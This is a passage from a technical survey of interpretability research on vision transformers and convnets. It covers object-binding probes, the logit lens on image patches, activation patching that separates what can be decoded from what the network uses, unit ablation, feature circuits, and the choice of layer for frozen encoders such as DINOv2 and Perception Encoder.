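Knowing the figure is not enough for object binding, since two dogs lying side by side both belong to it. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, therefore trained probes on pairs of patches. Given two tokens from the same image, $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, the probe estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

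$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{x}^{\top} W\, \mathbf{y} + b\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix, so the order of the patches makes no difference. The probe is called quadratic because it multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from the other.

A toy case shows why a linear probe fails at this task. Suppose each token is a single number, +1 on the dog and −1 on the sofa. The product of two tokens is +1 when both patches are on the same object and −1 when they are not, so its sign identifies matching pairs. The sum is 2 for two dog patches, −2 for two sofa patches and 0 for a mixed pair. Since the mixed pair lies between the two matching pairs, no single threshold on the sum can separate it from both.

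Like a quadratic probe, attention multiplies numbers from two tokens when it compares a query with a key. If the probe can decode the relation, the next attention step could in principle decode it.

Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a set of scenes with labelled objects. In the large version of DINOv2, the quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward and reached 90.20%. It beat the linear probe, as expected. It also beat a probe that first assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes, so the signal includes more than whether two patches share a class. Simpler measures of similarity between tokens, including the next layer's query-key product, did worse.

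Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" scores 72.6%. A single threshold on the distance between patch embeddings is a stricter baseline, scoring 77.16%.

| Model | Best accuracy (%) | Position of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2, base | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2, large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2, giant | 88.8 | 0.77 |
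| Supervised ViT, large | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP, large | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE, large | 76.3 | 0.13 |

MAE falls just short of the distance baseline. Li and colleagues conclude that binding comes from particular training objectives rather than from the architecture. A ViT with random weights would test this more directly.

DINOv2 may also have had an advantage because it received each image whole, at 518 pixels. The researchers fed CLIP a series of 224-pixel crops to match DINOv2's patch grid, and they describe a similar adjustment for the other models. A model that receives only part of a scene has less information for joining the parts of a large object. This might account for some of DINOv2's lead, but it doesn't explain why MAE did worse than CLIP and the supervised ViT.

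### Identical cars and the role of position

Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as parts of the cars and the boat's hull. In the middle layers, it separated the individual objects. In the late layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. This order suggests that a late layer can work well for finding cars but poorly for counting them, though the evidence is only one image.

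A transformer needs position information to separate exact copies, because attention would otherwise give identical patches the same output. In DINOv2-Large, a patch's coordinates became noticeably harder to predict at layer 21 of 24, which fits the late merging of the cars. Using probes, Pawlowsky and colleagues found plenty of position information in the output of a smaller DINOv2, so position information in the larger model may become less precise rather than disappear.

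In another test, Li and colleagues placed four copies of a car in one image and subtracted the tokens of the first car from the matching tokens of the others. The differences formed three separate clusters within three dimensions, one for each remaining car. They take this as evidence of a compact code for object identity, but tokens that encoded only position could produce the same clusters. Every patch in a copy is offset by the same amount from its match in the first car, so a roughly linear code for position would give that copy's patches similar differences without grouping them into an object.

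### Disturbing the binding signal

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used the probe's matrix to extract a "binding vector" from each token at layer 18. They shuffled these vectors among the patches of an image and measured segmentation with retrained linear read-outs. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel's category, and instance segmentation also separates objects of the same category.

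| Share of binding vectors shuffled | Semantic (mean IoU, %) | Instance (mean IoU, %) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

Instance segmentation lost 7 points and semantic segmentation lost 5. The larger drop in instance segmentation is reasonable for a signal that separates individual objects. The DINO loss, one part of DINOv2's training objective, rose by 9%. These results are better evidence than Sanghavi's removal of the distance direction, because the read-outs could adapt and the loss doesn't involve the probe.

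The shuffling experiment still doesn't isolate binding, because the extracted vectors may also carry category or texture information, and shuffling any equally large part of the tokens might do similar damage. Shuffling a random part of the same size would have been a useful control.

Li and colleagues also did the reverse, replacing each patch's binding vector with the average over its true object. Instance segmentation improved to 37.02%, but some improvement is expected because this method uses the correct masks. They say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks. In the two-car image, attention weights in the middle layers correlated only modestly with the probe's scores, at 0.16 to 0.20.

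### Why MAE does well on one test and badly on the other

The two MAE models ranked third and fifth of 25 at separating figure from ground in photographs, yet MAE came last on binding. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. MSRA-10K photographs have one main object, so a token only needs to encode which of two groups it belongs to. A figure-ground signal would also solve the same-object test in such a picture, as in the toy case with the dog and the sofa. But an ADE20K room may contain ten pieces of furniture, and knowing that two patches are both "figure" does little to show whether they belong to the same chair.

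But MAE can bind patches in some cases. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, used the same quadratic probe on synthetic images of two identical blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart on a plain background. The probe was given only pairs of patches from the blobs and classified whether both came from the same one. The blobs had the same colour, texture and figure-ground status, so none of these cues could tell them apart. The base-sized MAE scored 99.0%, the highest of seven models.

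The blobs probably suit MAE because restoring a missing patch requires continuing colours and contours from the patches around it, and continuing a contour is enough to follow a blob. A person in ADE20K has hair, a shirt and trousers that differ in colour and texture, so joining them into one object requires some knowledge of people. This would explain the results, but nobody has tested it directly, and the studies also used MAE models of different sizes.

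### Continuity as a cue for binding

Tartaglini and Lepori designed the blobs to test continuity, the Gestalt principle that elements along one smooth curve belong together. They trained the probes on intact images and tested them on two scrambled versions, one with each patch rotated in place and the other with the patches shuffled within each object's area. Both versions break the object's outline but keep its content and rough position. They repeated the test with pairs of identical open curves. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers, using the better of the two scrambled scores.

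| Model | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, 16-pixel patches | 99.0 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 79.2 |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel | 98.7 | 87.2 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
| Supervised ViT, 16-pixel | 95.5 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| Supervised ViT, 32-pixel | 95.5 | 83.6 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel | 91.3 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 80.5 |
| DINO, 16-pixel | 91.2 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
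| CLIP, 32-pixel | 90.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

Scrambling lowered every score, by 6 to 12 points for blobs and 9 to 17 for curves, but scores stayed far above the 50.1% that a constant answer would get on the blobs. Much of the probes' success therefore doesn't depend on a continuous outline. Proximity probably accounts for a large part of the remaining success. The drop may slightly overstate the role of continuity, because the probes had never seen scrambled images.

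Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They took a patch on a blob's outline and measured how much attention it received from its neighbours along the outline, then rotated the patch so that the curve no longer joined up and measured again. The head's continuity score is the first measurement divided by the second, so a score of 8 means the patch received eight times as much attention when it completed the curve.

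All the models had high-scoring heads, mostly in the first four layers. Attention to the patch fell steadily as the researchers slid it out of line. Largely the same heads scored highly on blobs, curves and real objects from ImageNet, with an average correlation of 0.66. In untrained ViTs, no head beyond the first layer showed any preference, so the networks learn this preference in training.

Disabling the five highest-scoring continuity heads before a given layer reduced the binding probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. For each model, the main results show the layer where this difference was largest, which makes a positive result easier to find. Disabling continuity heads typically had a more selective effect than disabling randomly chosen heads in at least one layer per model. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablation results positive but somewhat preliminary. It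 is still unknown how much continuity contributes in photographs, where colour and texture also help.

### What a token contains about other objects

Even if a network binds patches correctly, each token may carry information about other objects in the scene. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues measured this in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024), using COCO photographs that contained a primary object, such as a cat or dog, and a secondary one, such as a chair or couch. They balanced the combinations so that a probe couldn't predict the primary object from the secondary one.

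Let $A_{sp}$ be a linear probe's accuracy when it uses the secondary object's tokens to identify the primary object, and $A_{pp}$ its accuracy when it uses the primary object's own tokens. The measure of entanglement is

$$M_2 = \frac{A_{sp}}{A_{pp}}.$$

If the couch's tokens identify the animal 80% of the time and the animal's own tokens do so 90% of the time, $M_2$ is 0.89. A value of 1 would mean the couch's tokens identify the animal as well as the animal's own do. With two equally common animals, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the measure can't fall much below 0.5 in this example.

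All the models showed substantial entanglement. It was most striking in the supervised ViT, where a probe could identify the primary object from a token at a random place in the image 84% of the time, compared with 88% for a random token on the object. This task is far easier than the 1,000-class classification on which single patch tokens did poorly in Raghu and colleagues' study. Even so, being able to decode an object's class from a patch token doesn't show that the patch is on the object.

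CLIP's convnet version was less entangled. In its last layer, the primary object could be identified from a random position only 72% of the time. Khajuria and colleagues attribute this to convolution's local windows. This explanation holds only if the effective receptive field covers much less than the whole image, even in the last stage.

The primary object could usually be identified from the CLS token, but other objects often could not. In BLIP, a model trained to caption images, accuracy for the primary object was 91% from the CLS token and 92% from the object's own averaged tokens. For the secondary object, it was 66% and 81%. Objects that BLIP left out of its captions were harder to identify from either source, and accuracy fell more for the CLS token. The large CLIP model was an exception, with higher accuracy from the CLS token than from the object tokens.

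Khajuria and colleagues use "binding" to mean how well an object's own tokens reveal its category, which is not what Li and colleagues measured. The two properties differ in the late layers of DINOv2-Large, where the same-object probe began to merge identical cars but still grouped them correctly as cars.

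## How patches acquire the class, and what interventions show the network uses

In Khajuria and colleagues' tests, a trained probe could often identify a photograph's main object from a patch outside that object. A supervised ViT also has its own classifier, which normally receives only the final CLS token. Applying this classifier to the patch tokens at every layer shows when they begin to provide evidence for a class that it can use. Researchers call this method the logit lens, a name from work on language models. A logit is a class's score before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

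### The logit lens on image patches

The classifier is a matrix $E$ with one row per class, and each row has as many numbers as a token. A class's score is the dot product of its row with the token $\mathbf{x}$, so one multiplication gives all the scores:

$$\mathbf{s} = E\,\mathbf{x} .$$

Suppose tokens have only two numbers, and the rows are (2, 0) for "tabby cat", (0, 2) for "toilet seat" and (1, 1) for "bagel". The token (3, 1) then scores 6, 2 and 4, so the predicted class is "tabby cat". If the same token was (1, 2) a few blocks earlier, its scores were 2, 4 and 3, and the predicted class was "toilet seat". The method needs no training, because patch tokens have as many numbers as the CLS token.

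In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier of a ViT trained on ImageNet classes labels the patches on the cat as a cat and those on the toilet as a toilet after the last block. The map of predictions is therefore a rough segmentation, even though the ViT was not trained to segment images. The prediction for the animal changes with depth, from dog at the input to block 9 to cat at the input to block 10.

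The lens always assigns a patch one of the listed classes, whatever the patch shows. In another photograph, it labels the middle of a green apple as a bagel.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) also applies the method to the CLS token alone, to find the first layer at which the correct class scores highest.

### How patch tokens come to match the class

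A few striking pictures can't show how common this is. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, measured it on five validation images from every class of ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with labelled object regions. For each token, they ranked the classes by score and counted the number $q$ that scored above the correct one. With $|C|$ classes in total, the token's identifiability is

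$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{|C|} .$$

The value of $r$ is 1 when the correct class ranks first and 0.95 when 50 of the 1,000 classes outscore it. The average $r$ rose with layer depth in every ViT tested, for both patch tokens and the CLS token, though patch tokens varied more. The table gives the percentage of patch tokens for which the correct class ranked first after the last block.

| Model | What distinguishes it | Tokens with the correct class first (%) |
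|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 32-pixel patches, 12 blocks | 60.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16-pixel patches, 12 blocks | 67.04 |
| ViT-L/16 | 16-pixel patches, 24 blocks | 72.58 |
| MIIL | Pre-trained on cleaner labels | 78.52 |
| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64 |
| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on a different set of classes | 90.35 |
| GAP | Averages the patch tokens, with no CLS token | 52.09 |

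Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The CIFAR100 model chooses from only 100 classes, which makes its task easier.

These rates are surprisingly high, because the training loss of a standard ViT is not computed from its final patch tokens. The patches probably acquire the class because all tokens pass through the same weights, so the operations that write the class into the CLS token also act on the patches. Raghu and colleagues had found that single patch tokens in such a model classified images poorly. Part of the difference may arise because they trained new classifiers on ten images per class, while the network's own classifier had learned from the full training set.

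Vilas and colleagues also report that the share of images with at least one correct patch token was higher than the model's accuracy. They infer that misclassified images still contain information about the right class. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because each image has 49 or 196 patch tokens that could be correct but only one CLS token.

To find out where patches get the class, Vilas and colleagues set all attention between different patches in ViT-B/32 to zero. The rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance. Cutting the attention between the patches and the CLS token left the rate unchanged. In this network, patches acquire the class from one another and don't need the CLS token.

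The researchers cut the connections in a network trained to rely on them, so the fall to chance doesn't show that a single patch could never suggest a class. The ViT that Rathjens and colleagues fine-tuned after a similar cut classified most images correctly.

### The object's class on the background

The cat and the toilet in the photograph each have an ImageNet class. In most photographs the background has none, and the logit lens gives a much poorer outline of the object in those photographs. In ViT-B/32, patches on the object acquired its class earlier and more strongly than background patches did. But by the last block, the object's class was also the top prediction for 56.24% of background patches, compared with 71.91% of patches on the object, so a map of those predictions would extend far beyond the object's edge.

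Some background patches may copy the class from the object through attention. Others may be evidence for it themselves, as water is for a boat. Vilas and colleagues separated these explanations by deleting either the object's tokens or the background's before the first block:

| Tokens measured | Whole image (%) | Other region deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.91 | 44.70 |
| On the background | 56.24 | 38.68 |

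Object and background tokens each make the class easier to identify in the other. Even with the object's tokens removed, its class still ranked first in more than a third of the background tokens, so the network has learned to associate classes with their usual surroundings. The object's outline may also be a cue, because the remaining tokens keep their position vectors and the missing positions trace its shape. The experiment doesn't establish whether the network uses this outline.

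### What attention and the MLPs add

The same classifier can score what each part of a block adds to a token. For the MLP, it helps to treat each hidden unit as a pair of vectors. The *key* $\mathbf{k}_j$ determines how strongly the unit responds to a token, and the *value* $\mathbf{v}_j$ is what the unit adds in return:

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j g(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j)\,\mathbf{v}_j ,$$

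where $g$ is the nonlinear function GELU. If $E\mathbf{v}_j$ is largest for "tabby cat", the unit pushes any token that activates it towards that class. Attention has a similar decomposition, except that its keys respond to patterns in other tokens as well. (These keys and values are not the vectors of the same names inside an attention head.)

In every model, attention raised the correct class's score in more tokens than expected by chance during at least some stages. The MLPs did this mainly around the second-to-last block, and elsewhere they raised the score less often than chance. The MLPs' value vectors also matched single classes more closely than attention's did. So attention makes weaker updates to many tokens, starting earlier, while the MLPs make strong updates late in the network.

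In ViT-B/32, the MLPs influenced the tokens' predictions most in block 11, and attention did so most in block 12. This order makes sense because the network classifies from the CLS token, which can last receive information from the patches in block 12's attention step. Block 11 therefore has the last MLP whose changes to the patches can affect the answer. In the GAP model, which averages the patch tokens after block 12, the last MLP had the most influence.

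In every model except GAP, the most active units in the second-to-last MLP were more likely to promote the right class in correctly classified images than in misclassified ones. This is a correlation, so it does not show that the units caused the correct classifications.

### The network's own classifier or a fitted probe

A linear probe finds the direction that best separates the classes, even if the network doesn't use that direction. The network does use the rows of $E$, at least for the CLS token at the end. Vilas and colleagues prefer the logit lens mainly for this reason, and also because it needs no training images and no separate fit for each layer.

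To support the argument, they applied $E$ to the CLS token in each block and calculated how much the correct class would gain if the token's attention to a given patch increased slightly. Adding these gains over all blocks and heads gave each patch an importance score. When they removed up to 60% of the patches, starting with the least important, ViT-B/32's accuracy held steady or sometimes improved. Linear probes fitted to ten images per class often identified the class more accurately than $E$ in the inner layers, but ranking patches by the probes' scores didn't predict which ones the network needed.

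The comparison is uneven because one ranking estimates a patch's effect on the CLS token, while the other measures only how readable the class is at that patch. Ranking patches by their identifiability under $E$ would have isolated the effect of the choice of classifier. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the importance scores than for the logit lens itself.

The same doubt applies to language models. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a later layer may overwrite a prediction that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never rank first.

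### What a list of classes can't express

ImageNet has no class for the lines, curves and grid positions that early layers represent. A token that accurately records the line of the dog's back might score highest for "bagel" or "abaya", or give every class a similar score. A weak reading from the lens therefore doesn't mean a layer contains little information. In Sanghavi's ViT, boundaries were easiest to decode around layer 5, well before the class appeared in most patches.

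A vocabulary of words is less restrictive. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the lens to vision-language models, in which a language model receives image patches as tokens and can read each one out as a word. Patches on a plate gave nothing informative in early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name appeared in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" came later. Three examples are too few to establish a general order in which names and attributes appear.

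Researchers can also decode a layer into a picture. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used a 48-block CLIP network whose output normally guides an image generator. They gave the generator the vector from an intermediate layer instead, a method called Diffusion Lens. On eight ImageNet photographs, the generated pictures began to resemble the originals only around layer 30. Earlier layers may still have contained the image, because the generator learned to use final outputs and so has the same difficulty with early layers as a classifier does.

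The pictures for individual attention heads were poor too, and they didn't agree well with those for the residual stream. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore developed the Diffusion Steering Lens, which exaggerates one head's contribution. If $x$ is the head's output for the photograph and $x^*$ its output for an image of random noise, the method substitutes

$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*), \qquad \alpha = 100 .$$

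It also holds every later head and MLP at its value for the noise image, so they can't add anything from the photograph. With $x = 0.5$ and $x^* = 0.2$, the new value is 30.2, far outside the normal range. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that steering this strong may alter what the head represents and the generator can introduce artefacts.

Takatsuki and colleagues checked the heads' pictures by intervention. Disabling a head tended to change the network's output more when its picture resembled the photograph, though some of these heads had little effect. They also pasted a flower over photographs and disabled the heads whose pictures showed a flower. This moved the output back towards the output for the original photograph, and further than disabling randomly chosen heads did. The output is CLIP's vector for the image, so the test didn't involve a predicted class. Early layers remained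 hard to visualise, and they suggest decoding patch tokens as a next step.

### Decodable information and information the network uses

A probe or a lens can show that a property is decodable from a layer. If an intervention on the property changes a later layer, some later computation must depend on the property, but that computation might not influence the answer. The intervention shows that classification depends on the property only if it also changes the predicted class.

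Most of the evidence on boundaries, figure-ground organisation and scene layout shows only that they can be decoded. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* acknowledges that its method can't show how figure-ground information affects anything else the network does. Sanghavi found that swapping the tokens' components along a distance direction affected later layers, and Li and colleagues found that shuffling binding vectors affected segmentation and the training loss. Neither study measured a change in the predicted class.

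Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what can be decoded from one network with what affects its prediction. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 to classify images by the number of black rectangles in them, from 1 to 10. The rectangles filled whole patches, and the rest of the image was empty. The network reached 100% accuracy.

They then used activation patching. An image with a square and a rectangle gives the answer 2, and the same image without the rectangle gives 1. The researchers copied a token from one image's run into the same position and layer of the other's, ran the remaining blocks, and checked whether the answer changed. They separately trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

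| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Early | Low | Yes, if the copy adds or removes an object |
| Object patch | Middle | Moderate and rising | Yes, even if both images have that object |
| Object patch | Final | Above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | High | Yes |

Copying object patches in the middle layers had a surprising effect. Both images contain the square, so copying its token adds no object, yet the prediction moved to the source image's count. The effect was imprecise. When the source image had one rectangle and three squares, copying the rectangle's token in layers 6 to 8 changed the answer from 1 to 2, not to 4.

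Some of the mismatch follows from the architecture, since copying patch tokens after the last attention step can't affect the answer, however well they encode the count. Copying the CLS token in a middle layer can also have no effect, because later blocks collect the count again from patches that still belong to the other image. Huang and Chang offer a similar account but call it preliminary. The network was trained to count simple shapes, so these effects may occur at different layers in an ordinary classifier. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can score 90% on a token that has no influence on the answer.

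### Removing units from a scene classifier

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit from a convnet hardly affected overall accuracy but greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested which units matter for each class in a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They removed units by forcing their outputs to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell each class from all the others, where guessing scores 50%. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered this accuracy on training images, then tested groups of units on separate images.

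| Units removed | "Ski resort" against the rest (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0 | – |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 0.27 |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which make sense for a ski resort. Across all classes, removing the 20 most important units lowered the average score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%. These results show that the important units affect the predicted class.

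A unit may contribute something other than the concept it is named for. A "snow" unit, for example, may also respond to clouds or white walls. Removing it shows that the unit matters for recognizing ski resorts, but the reason could be something other than snow. The important units were mostly detectors for objects and materials. The experiment didn't test boundary units like those in InceptionV1, so it doesn't show whether a convnet's scene labels depend on object outlines.

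The same study found stronger evidence about layout in a network that generates images. Turning off 20 tree units in a generator of church scenes removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating door units added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree, so the effect of those units depends on the surrounding scene. Because this network generates images, the results don't show that a classifier uses layout in the same way.

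### Tracing features to a class

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also uses its sparse-autoencoder features to trace how a ViT reaches a prediction. It links features in neighbouring layers into a circuit, a small network that accounts for one prediction. Let $u$ be the activity of an earlier feature, $u_0$ its median over the data set, $d$ a feature in the next layer and $m$ the class score. The importance of the link is approximately

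$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u_0) .$$

Suppose a "graffiti" feature has an activity of 3 and a median activity of 0. If each unit of its activity adds 0.5 to a "freight car" feature, and each unit of the "freight car" feature adds 2 to the class score, the link between the two features has a strength of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. The method keeps the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer with the strongest links to them, and so on back to the first layer.

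In a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the top features in layers 0 to 5 responded to green. A feature for round shapes appeared at layer 6, one for round fruit at layer 8, and one for Granny Smith apples at layer 9. The Granny Smith feature remained through the last layer. By the estimate, features for colour and shape therefore contribute to this prediction. This account covers only one image, and people named the features.

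The researchers also traced what activates individual features in the middle of a circuit. A layer 3 detector for the upper half of a curve drew on simpler curve and line detectors, which drew on colour contrast, much as in InceptionV1. Another layer 3 feature responded to the left side of objects and received input from features for positions in the frame. This suggests one way a network could turn absolute position into the layout of an object. However, the circuit also included an error term, the part of the tokens that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

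These links are estimated from gradients, so the researchers tested them on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Averaged over circuit sizes, circuits in the supervised ViT accounted for 94.1% of the class score, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features. Disabling a circuit's features in one layer reduced the activity of its features in later layers by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The links therefore capture real effects on later layers, although disabling random features also has a considerable effect.

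The freight car is the clearest case of an effect on the class. Many freight cars in ImageNet carry graffiti, so a network can learn to treat graffiti as evidence for one. The circuit for a single photograph contained features for graffiti, containers and wheels, and the researchers disabled the graffiti feature. They repeated this for seven classes already known to have such misleading cues. To measure the result, they asked how often an image of the real class outscored an image with only the cue:

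| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Real class outscores the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature disabled per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix, which analyses the full training set | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Disabling one feature produced most of the improvement that SpuFix achieved with far more data. Accuracy changed little, which suggests that the edit did little general damage. Disabling other features from the same circuits would test more directly whether the gain depended on choosing the misleading one.

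The circuits average each feature over all patches to keep the diagram readable, so they lose the feature's position. They can show that a "wheel" feature contributes to "freight car", but not whether the network needs the wheel to be under the container. A circuit for scene layout would have to keep the positions.

### An attention head that shifts figure-ground choice

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, directly changed a model's choice between figure and background. They used BEiT, which is trained to restore hidden patches. Their images showed a dart, a four-sided shape like an arrowhead with a notch in one side, and they hid the patches covering the notch. BEiT could fill these in by extending the dark figure to make a triangle, which is convex, or leave the notch as light background. Over 10,000 darts of varying size,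 angle and position, it generally favoured the triangle.

BEiT restores a patch by choosing from a fixed vocabulary of small image pieces, so the logit lens works here with pieces in place of classes. For an output $\mathbf{o}$ from any part of the network, the researchers computed

$$a = \mathbf{o}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_{\text{figure}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{ground}}),$$

where the two $\mathbf{v}$ vectors stand for dark and light pieces. A positive $a$ favours the triangle. In the residual stream, the median stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and became clearly positive only in the last. The values there also varied widely between darts.

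Attention head 9 in the first layer shifted BEiT's predictions slightly but consistently toward the triangle, while a head in layer 9 shifted them the other way. When Arnold and Gröbner multiplied the first-layer head's output by 0.3, the predictions moved closer to the dart, and in their example the restored image kept its notch. They suggest that the early head introduces a weak preference for convex shapes that later layers build on.

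Scaling the head affects the restored patches, but it is less certain that the head encodes convexity. The triangle always required dark pieces and the dart light ones, so a head that tended to fill gaps with dark pixels would produce the same results. Testing light darts on a dark background would distinguish the two explanations. The researchers tried several heads but report the scaling result for only this one, so it is unclear how unusual its effect is. Because the model output image pieces, the experiment doesn't show that figure-ground organisation affects how an image is classified.

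### Why probes find figure and ground earlier

The late decision in BEiT seems to conflict with the 25-model study, in which probes usually found figure-ground information most easily around the middle of the network. Both results can be right, partly because a probe learns a new direction at every layer, while Arnold and Gröbner used one fixed direction, the difference between dark and light pieces in the output vocabulary. If a middle layer encoded "this patch belongs to the figure" along some other direction, a probe would find it, but $a$ would stay near zero. An $a$ of zero can therefore occur even when the network has already distinguished figure from ground.

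The tasks also differ. Most of the photographs used for the probes showed a complete object, and the probe only had to label patches that the network was given. The dart's missing patches had two plausible completions, and BEiT had to produce one. A network could separate a visible dog from a sofa by the middle layers and still determine the contents of a hidden patch only in the last layers.

Finally, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* used a base-sized BEiT trained further on class labels, while Arnold and Gröbner needed a version that still predicted image pieces. With the label-trained BEiT, the probes scored 97.8% on photographs but only 63.2% on the convexity images. New probes trained on the convexity images reached 93.5%, so the tokens contained information about convexity, but the direction that separated figure from ground in photographs picked up little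 of it. A direction taken from BEiT's output vocabulary could also miss it.

Running both methods on the same darts and the same version of BEiT would test this explanation. If a probe could predict the eventual completion from the middle layers, changing the tokens along the probe's direction should also change the completion.

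## Which layer and which tokens to read

Engineers who build an object detector or a question-answering system on a frozen network also have to choose a layer, and they can measure how much a poor choice hurts performance. Their results add evidence about where information is easy to use, often from much larger models than those in the probe studies.

### Perception Encoder

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer ViT with 1.9 billion parameters to match images and videos with captions, much as CLIP does. They then froze it and tested its layers on other tasks. For tracking, they carried an object's mask through a video by matching patch vectors between frames, with no further training. They fitted a linear probe for segmentation on ADE20K and a larger decoder for estimating depth on NYU Depth V2. Each cell gives the best layer's score, then the last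 layer's, with the best layer in brackets.

| Model | Tracking (%) | Segmentation (mean IoU, %) | Distance error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large (24 layers) | 39.4, 37.1 (17) | 39.4, 38.3 (19) | 0.366, 0.397 (19) |
| AIMv2, trained to write captions (24) | 54.7, 29.3 (13) | 41.6, 31.9 (20) | 0.311, 0.326 (16) |
| DINOv2, giant (40) | 58.5, 58.5 (40) | 48.7, 48.4 (37) | 0.279, 0.290 (27) |
| Perception Encoder (50) | 56.8, 42.8 (32) | 41.5, 38.6 (44) | 0.249, 0.309 (39) |
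| The same, after spatial alignment (50) | 61.5, 61.5 (50) | 49.3, 48.9 (49) | 0.262, 0.275 (46) |

Reading Perception Encoder at its output lowers its tracking score by 14 points and its segmentation score by about 3, and raises its distance error by 24%. DINOv2 does almost as well at its output, perhaps because part of its training loss acts directly on the patch tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP whose training also includes a spatial loss, still drops from 51.4 to 45.3 in tracking between its fifteenth layer and its last.

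The best layer also depends on the read-out. Up to layer 32, Perception Encoder's tokens attend mostly to their surroundings. At layer 33, a few background tokens become "global" tokens that all other tokens attend to. Tracking compares raw patch vectors and can't correct for this, so it works best just before the change. The other two tasks have trained read-outs and do best several layers later.

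Bolya and colleagues also retraced their series of improvements to the standard CLIP recipe, using a 24-layer model. The changes, such as raising the image resolution in stages, improved object detection from the best layer by almost 10 points, but detection from the last layer stopped improving early in the series. They infer that the last six layers act as a decoder that builds the single vector for the whole image, at the expense of more general features.

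The researchers trained the network further in two ways to move the useful features to its output. For language tasks, they discarded the last three layers, connected layer 47 to a small language model and trained the two networks together. In a trial, layer 47 scored 78.1 on average, compared with 76.9 for layer 41 and 75.9 for layer 50. For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce the original network's layer 41 while hiding 75% of the patches. They also trained it to match the similarities between patches implied by the masks of SAM 2.1, a segmentation model. Training with layer 41 alone left tracking weak, while training with the masks alone improved tracking but harmed everything else. With both, the last layer came close to the best on every task, though the lowest distance error rose slightly, from 0.249 to 0.262.

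Layer 39 therefore holds information about scene distance that a decoder can use. Like a probe's success, this doesn't show that the original network uses distance to match a picture with a caption. Similarly, if a classifier's middle layers do well on a new task, that doesn't show that the classifier uses the same information for its original task.

### Patch features that degrade during training

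The best point in training can also differ between tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained a ViT with 7 billion parameters for a million iterations. Image classification from the CLS token kept improving, but segmentation from the patch tokens declined after about 200,000 iterations and eventually fell below its early level.

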